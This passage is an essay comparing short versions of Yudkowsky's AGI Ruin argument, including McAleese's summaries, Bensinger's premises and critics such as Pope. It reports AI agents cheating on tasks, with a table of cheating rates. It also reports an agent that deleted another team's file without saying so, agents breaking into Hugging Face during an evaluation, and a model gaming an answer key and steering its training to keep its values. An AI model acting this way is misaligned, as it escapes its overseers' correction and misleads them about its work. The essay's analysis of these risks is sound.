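In this mild case, searching harder still helps. It stops helping when the errors can grow much larger than the real differences in quality, and an AI that can deceive its rater can make the error arbitrarily large. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to go further, killing everyone who might interfere and keeping permanent control of the reward. McAleese says the AI might deceive or replace its operators, but leaves out why this would be lethal.

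McAleese's cleaning robot that shuts its eye illustrates point 19 well. Rewarding the robot for a clean room instead would leave a similar problem. Its makers would still need a way to find out whether the room is clean, such as a second camera or a person's report, and a clever enough robot could interfere with either. Yudkowsky says that we know of no function of a webcam's picture that guarantees the safety of people outside the frame. The example understates the danger he describes, since anyone can open the robot's eye again.

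On point 20, McAleese says that human raters have biases, so an AI that learned only from them would learn a distorted version of human values. He omits the most interesting part of Yudkowsky's argument, which is that the errors follow regular patterns, so a better learner will learn them too. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the most accurate model of their ratings will include that preference, and collecting more of the same ratings won't remove it.

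Today's agents exploit bad measures. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios. The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA.

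| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread is encouraging for Yudkowsky's critics because it suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating without a new theory of alignment. But an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs will cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs, and a model that recognises the test may cheat more when it isn't being tested. Yudkowsky's argument also concerns systems so powerful that one successful deception could be fatal.

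Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of doom at around 5%, rejects the idea that a trained AI will want its reward. He says that language models predict text without wanting to predict it well, just as water runs downhill without digging out the lakebed to sink lower.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well in an evaluation look more like the digging kind. Companies train such agents on tasks as well as text, so Pope may still have been right about the language models of his day. In any case, his objection removes only half the problem. If training on a reward doesn't produce an AI that wants the reward, developers have to work out what it will want instead.

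### The missing evolution argument

McAleese gives this question one sentence: "Outer optimization doesn't always lead to inner optimization in that direction." A newcomer is unlikely to understand it, and McAleese omits Yudkowsky's evidence, which is human evolution.

In this analogy, natural selection is the training process and the spread of a person's genes is the reward. People evolved a taste for sweet food and sex, which once helped them leave descendants, but they didn't evolve a wish to spread their genes. Many people understand genetics and still don't want as many children as possible.

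Yudkowsky also sees a warning in the timing. He places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability, and says humans broke with the goal of reproductive fitness during the burst of technology near the end, rather than immediately after farming began. Anyone checking for the problem during the first four-fifths of that period would have found nothing wrong.

In points 21 and 22, Yudkowsky explains why he expects the same from AI. Suppose a company trains two AIs to help customers, and helping always earns a high rating. One ends up wanting to help and the other ends up wanting high ratings. Both behave well, so training has no reason to change either. But if one of them wrongly believes that a shop is open on Sundays, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Yudkowsky concludes that abilities will carry over to new situations better than good goals do.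 He adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core for training to find, but that alignment has no such core. McAleese reports the conclusion without these reasons.

Pope thinks that the evolution analogy tells us almost nothing about AI. He compares the two learning processes level by level:

| What it does | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
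| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Brain activity | Activations |

Evolution changes the genome, while AI training changes the weights directly. A modern person has a genome similar to an ancient person's, but she learned her values from scratch in a different world rather than bringing ancient values into it. Pope says the comparison with evolution therefore exaggerates how much a single trained AI will change when it meets new situations. He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them value it, whereas an AI will learn about human values during training.

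Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in point 15. He predicted that readers would say AI training passes more information to the learner than evolution does, and replied that evolution is our only example of an outer process producing general intelligence. This doesn't really answer Pope, who denies that evolution is the right kind of example. Shlegeris takes a middle position. He praises the analogy as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, but says they leave out many differences.

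A better reply is that understanding a value is different from holding it. An AI that knows what people want could use that knowledge to help them or to please its raters. Pope himself thinks training almost never produces an AI whose goal is to maximise the training objective, which is close to Yudkowsky's point 16. They disagree about whether the goals the AI gets instead will be good enough. Pope's remedy for bad goals is to avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy.

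According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about how goals carry over, but it also fits Pope's advice, since the training had rewarded cheating. A cleaner test of point 16 would use a reward that doesn't favour cheating and check whether the model still acquired the wrong goal.

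*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that during training, Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer to a problem was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it. It reasoned that training would reward honesty less than going for the score. N8 Programs also lists Fable 5.2 among models showing "sparks of scheming", because it tried to steer its training to preserve its values. Its motives look well-meant, but a developer who had got those values wrong would want to be able to change them.

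Point 17, which McAleese omits, is about giving an AI a particular inner property and verifying that it is there. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2 shows some progress on verification, since Anthropic's tools could link the model's suspicion of being tested to particular choices. Finding such a link is still much easier than ensuring that an AI has the right goal.

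## How readers responded, and other short versions

McAleese's summary drew very little recorded response. In June 2026, his LessWrong author page showed 45 points for it and two comments, one of them his own reply. (Points are votes, and established members' votes count for more.) A review of technical safety research that he co-wrote in 2024 had 202 points and 35 comments. The only other person to comment on the summary was confident enough to rewrite McAleese's sentences, so neither comment shows how well a newcomer understood it.

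A search for the summary's title turns up no reading list that recommends it, though a list could link to the post without using its title. In *James Oofou's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Oofou asked for a single article that set out the case for AI doom. Suggestions included Yudkowsky's list itself, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, and an introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo. The person who suggested Mowshowitz's commentary wanted a more understandable version of Yudkowsky's arguments but didn't mention McAleese, who had tried to write one.

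### The argument over pivotal acts

The commenter on McAleese's summary thought its purpose was to reach people outside the forum's echo chamber, and offered plainer wording for most of the first main section. McAleese took many of the suggestions, and some are still visible. The commenter complained that he used the term "alignment problem" before explaining it, and he now defines it there. The commenter also suggested adding that people invented nuclear weapons at about the same time as radiation therapy, and the text now pairs nuclear bombs with chemotherapy.

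The larger request was to delete the section on pivotal acts. The reader called it "wildly inappropriate to suggest to a tech executive or top military brass", and thought such people could hear about pivotal acts later if one proved necessary. McAleese kept the section because he considered it a key part of the original essay, but he rewrote it to emphasise the definition, removed the example "burn all GPUs", and tried to take out anything else that might offend.

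McAleese was right to keep the pivotal act in his summary. Without it, an executive could reasonably reply that her company will build only weak, safe systems. McAleese says elsewhere that somebody else will build a stronger system, but the pivotal act is Yudkowsky's answer to what anyone could do about that. Waiting to raise the subject also fits badly with Yudkowsky's view that the leading developer will have only a couple of years before others catch up.

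Removing the example did more damage, because Yudkowsky uses it in *AGI Ruin* to test proposals. He asks how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately, because the system would be either too weak to do this or too powerful to align easily. McAleese now describes a pivotal act as something difficult that significantly reduces existential risk and might need a lot of coordination. A reader could take this to mean an AGI that helps diplomats negotiate a treaty, and wouldn't see why such a system must be dangerous.

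MIRI made nearly the opposite choice in its web edition, replacing "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in point 6 but keeping the example of burning GPUs and Yudkowsky's explanation that he doesn't advocate it. That seems a better compromise, since the phrase is milder and readers can still see how much power he has in mind.

The exchange may also explain two places where the summary departs from Yudkowsky. The reader quoted the section's heading as "We need an AGI that will perform a pivotal act", but the heading now begins "We might need". McAleese apparently also added his overly demanding definition of the alignment problem for this reader.

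The reader planned to continue but was short of energy and stopped at the pivotal-act section. They never put the technical sections into plain language, though those sections probably needed it more.

### Why would an AI want to kill anyone?

A newcomer learns from the summary that an AI could hack into infrastructure, manipulate people and invent new weapons, but not why it would want to. McAleese never states the orthogonality thesis. He mentions instrumental convergence once, without explaining it, when he says that corrigibility conflicts with "the self-preservation instrumental convergent goal". He comes closest to giving a motive when he says that an AI might deceive or replace its operators to get more reward, but this doesn't explain why it would kill everyone on Earth.

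The commenter had offered a comparison that would have helped, with how people used their intelligence against chickens and gorillas. Most people have nothing against chickens but keep and kill them for meat, which is close to the idea that an AI could destroy us without hating us. The comparison doesn't appear in the current text.

Yudkowsky's original has the same gap, but he at least tells newcomers to start elsewhere. McAleese leaves out that advice, so his readers may conclude that the argument itself is incomplete, or that Yudkowsky thinks intelligence makes machines malicious.

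Some readers had trouble with this even in the original. In the thread that Oofou started, one person complained that Yudkowsky assumes an AGI "will default to murderism". Another called this false, but guessed that the complaint was really about the lack of a section defending instrumental convergence. A third recommended the list as comprehensive, but said it was rather advanced and "skips over the two basic bits."

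MIRI's edition solves the problem by explaining both premises before point 1, in about 150 words. It adds that, as a result, an AI with a bad goal would have reason to persuade its programmers that it was friendly and to show no sign of trouble until it was almost certain to win. A reader who knows this will understand why so many of the later points are about deception. A similar explanation would have added less than a minute to McAleese's eight-minute post.

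*The basic case for doom*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also tries to separate a simple argument from Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides. Its second step is that a superintelligent AI will act like an agent pursuing long-term goals. Readers still need to know why those goals might be the wrong ones, and why that would be fatal.

### Bensinger's two versions

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in terms of plans rather than agents. He asks readers to imagine picking one at random from all the plans that would succeed in building a fast computer copy of a human brain. The project is so hard that a successful plan would usually involve gaining a lot of knowledge and power. Plans are also more likely to succeed if they include steps to gather resources and remove threats. People are made of useful atoms and might build a rival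 AI, so carrying out most of these plans would kill us, even if no one wrote them out of hatred.

This is a good way to explain instrumental convergence to someone who suspects the argument depends on machines becoming conscious. But AI companies don't pick plans at random, so Bensinger also has to argue that current methods produce something closer to a random plan than to one a civilisation of brilliant, decent people would choose. He says human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain, which an AI wouldn't acquire just by being raised like a child. Training on human text doesn't guarantee decency either, since a system can model people without being like them.

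The number of bad plans matters less than how strongly training favours good ones. Suppose there are a million lethal plans for every harmless one. A plan chosen at random would almost certainly kill us, but if training made an AI a million times more likely to choose any given harmless plan than any given lethal one, our chances of survival would be even. Bensinger's argument therefore depends at least as much on his claim about training, which optimists dispute, as on his claim about plans.

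His second version responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for a standard source that laid out the argument with premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) offered five premises about "STEM-level" AGI, meaning AGI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do.

| Premise | Claim |
|---|---|
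| 1. Instrumental pressures | An AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can |
| 2. Value loading | Early AGIs won't value human survival |
| 3. Early capabilities | Developers will make early AGIs capable enough to kill everyone |
| 4. Conditional ruin | If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then premises 1–3 make it very likely that early AGI will kill everyone |
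| 5. Inadequacy | Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first |

He expects the first three by default, without such breakthroughs. Instrumental convergence is the main support for premise 1, and orthogonality is part of the case for premise 2. Bensinger points out that premise 1 needs an unusually strong form of instrumental convergence, in which most goals give an AI reason both to seek power and to kill everyone whenever it finds an easy and reliable way to do so. Someone like Paul Christiano, who expects a misaligned AI to take power but not necessarily to kill everyone, can see exactly which premise to reject, which is much harder to do with McAleese's summary.

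A drawback of the format is that it makes extinction seem to require five separate things to go wrong. A reader who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, will multiply the probabilities and get 59%. Bensinger thinks this is backwards. In his earlier post, he says that many paths lead to disaster and that survival requires several things to go right. He calls the structure artificial because he doesn't think anyone came to expect AGI ruin by this kind of deduction. He thinks people's confidence comes from many separate observations.

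### McAleese's second attempt

On 24 January 2026, McAleese returned to the subject with *IABIED Book Review*, a 25-minute post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had found that many existing reviews, often by journalists, barely covered the main arguments or misunderstood them. He divides the book's case into four claims:

1. General intelligence is extremely powerful and potentially dangerous.
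2. People will probably build artificial superintelligence in the near future.
3. Aligning it is extremely difficult.
4. A misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction, and this would be bad.

McAleese assumes that the first, second and fourth claims are true and spends the review on the third. He thinks sophisticated critics dispute that claim most, and that policy depends on it. In his view, we should stop building superintelligence if alignment is extremely hard, but go ahead and enjoy the results if it is easy.

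Taking the fourth claim for granted leaves part of the old gap open. One commenter argued that people and mushrooms coexist without trouble despite an enormous difference in intelligence, so we might need to avoid only the very worst kinds of AI. Mushrooms may have fared well because they have little that we want, and animals that live where we want to farm have done worse. But newcomers will have this kind of doubt, and a reply noted only that the review had set the question aside.

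McAleese explains orthogonality this time, using the book's story of alien birds who care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests. He also spends several pages on the inner alignment problem, which he had covered in a single sentence in 2022, and adds a real example that the book doesn't mention. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained an AI on a game called CoinRun and always put the coin it was supposed to collect at the end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin at random, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed it.

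Training with the coin in many different places can break the tie between the right goal and the wrong one. But a commenter argued that such ties are rare outside toy examples, and that more often the wrong goal scores slightly better because of small biases in the data that nobody knows about. Human raters, for instance, turned out to reward agreeableness more than sincerity, which produced a wave of flattering chatbots. More varied training won't help if the new examples have the same bias. This is an important addition to McAleese's explanation, and it relates to Yudkowsky's point that human raters make regular errors.

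*IABIED Book Review* sets the book's three reasons for expecting alignment to be hard against three replies that McAleese distils from its critics.

| The book's reason | The critics' reply |
|---|---|
| Human values are a tiny target among all possible goals | They may be a natural concept that AIs trained on human text tend to learn |
| Training is an imprecise way to give an AI goals | Training adjusts every weight directly, and today's chatbots are mostly helpful and polite |
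| Alignment is like building space probes, nuclear reactors or secure computers, where one flaw can be fatal | Neural networks are more forgiving, and often still work if someone swaps two nearby layers |

One argument behind the first reply is also relevant to Bensinger's random plans. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point. Neural networks still predict well because training favours the useful curves, though counting curves would lead you to expect them to fail. McAleese isn't sure how relevant this is to alignment, but he takes it as a warning that a convincing theoretical argument can be completely wrong. A commenter accepts that AIs may learn human values but still expects disaster, because people seek power and put themselves above other animals, which they treat much less kindly than we would want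 a superintelligence to treat us.

On the second reply, McAleese finds the good behaviour of current chatbots compelling, but points out that aligning a superintelligence could be vastly harder. He says he was confident the book was right after summarising it, but became much less sure after writing out the objections. On balance he finds the book "somewhat more convincing" than its critics.

His advice is to assign probabilities to different outcomes, keep updating them, and favour actions that look good from many points of view, such as safety research, international cooperation and agreed limits on what AIs may do. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer whether to stop building superintelligence, which he had called the crucial question. In the comments he said the conclusion was probably the weakest part of the post. He had asked Google's AI model Gemini to write a conclusion, but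 found the result too optimistic.

The review had 90 points and 39 comments by June 2026. It was about a much-discussed book, and LessWrong's moderators "curated" it, or picked it out for more readers to see, so these numbers don't prove that it was clearer than the 2022 summary. But some comments came from newcomers. A scientist who had only recently started following the debate asked whether a weaker AI might do great harm simply because its owners didn't share most people's interests. Another commenter, who called herself "just an old woman in an armchair", worried about teaching an AI human values at all. She thought a single tabloid would teach it to value fame, fortune and getting away with wrongdoing.

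The curator praised the review as a clear, succinct account of both sides that didn't seem to lose much, although they were fairly pessimistic about AI and didn't find the counterarguments persuasive. They complained that McAleese had left out the critics they most wanted to hear from, such as Buck Shlegeris. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but he isn't persuaded of its thesis. Someone who already accepts most of the book's case will probably learn more from his objections than from those of critics who reject nearly all of it. McAleese's appendix recommends four other reviews of the book, but not Shlegeris's.
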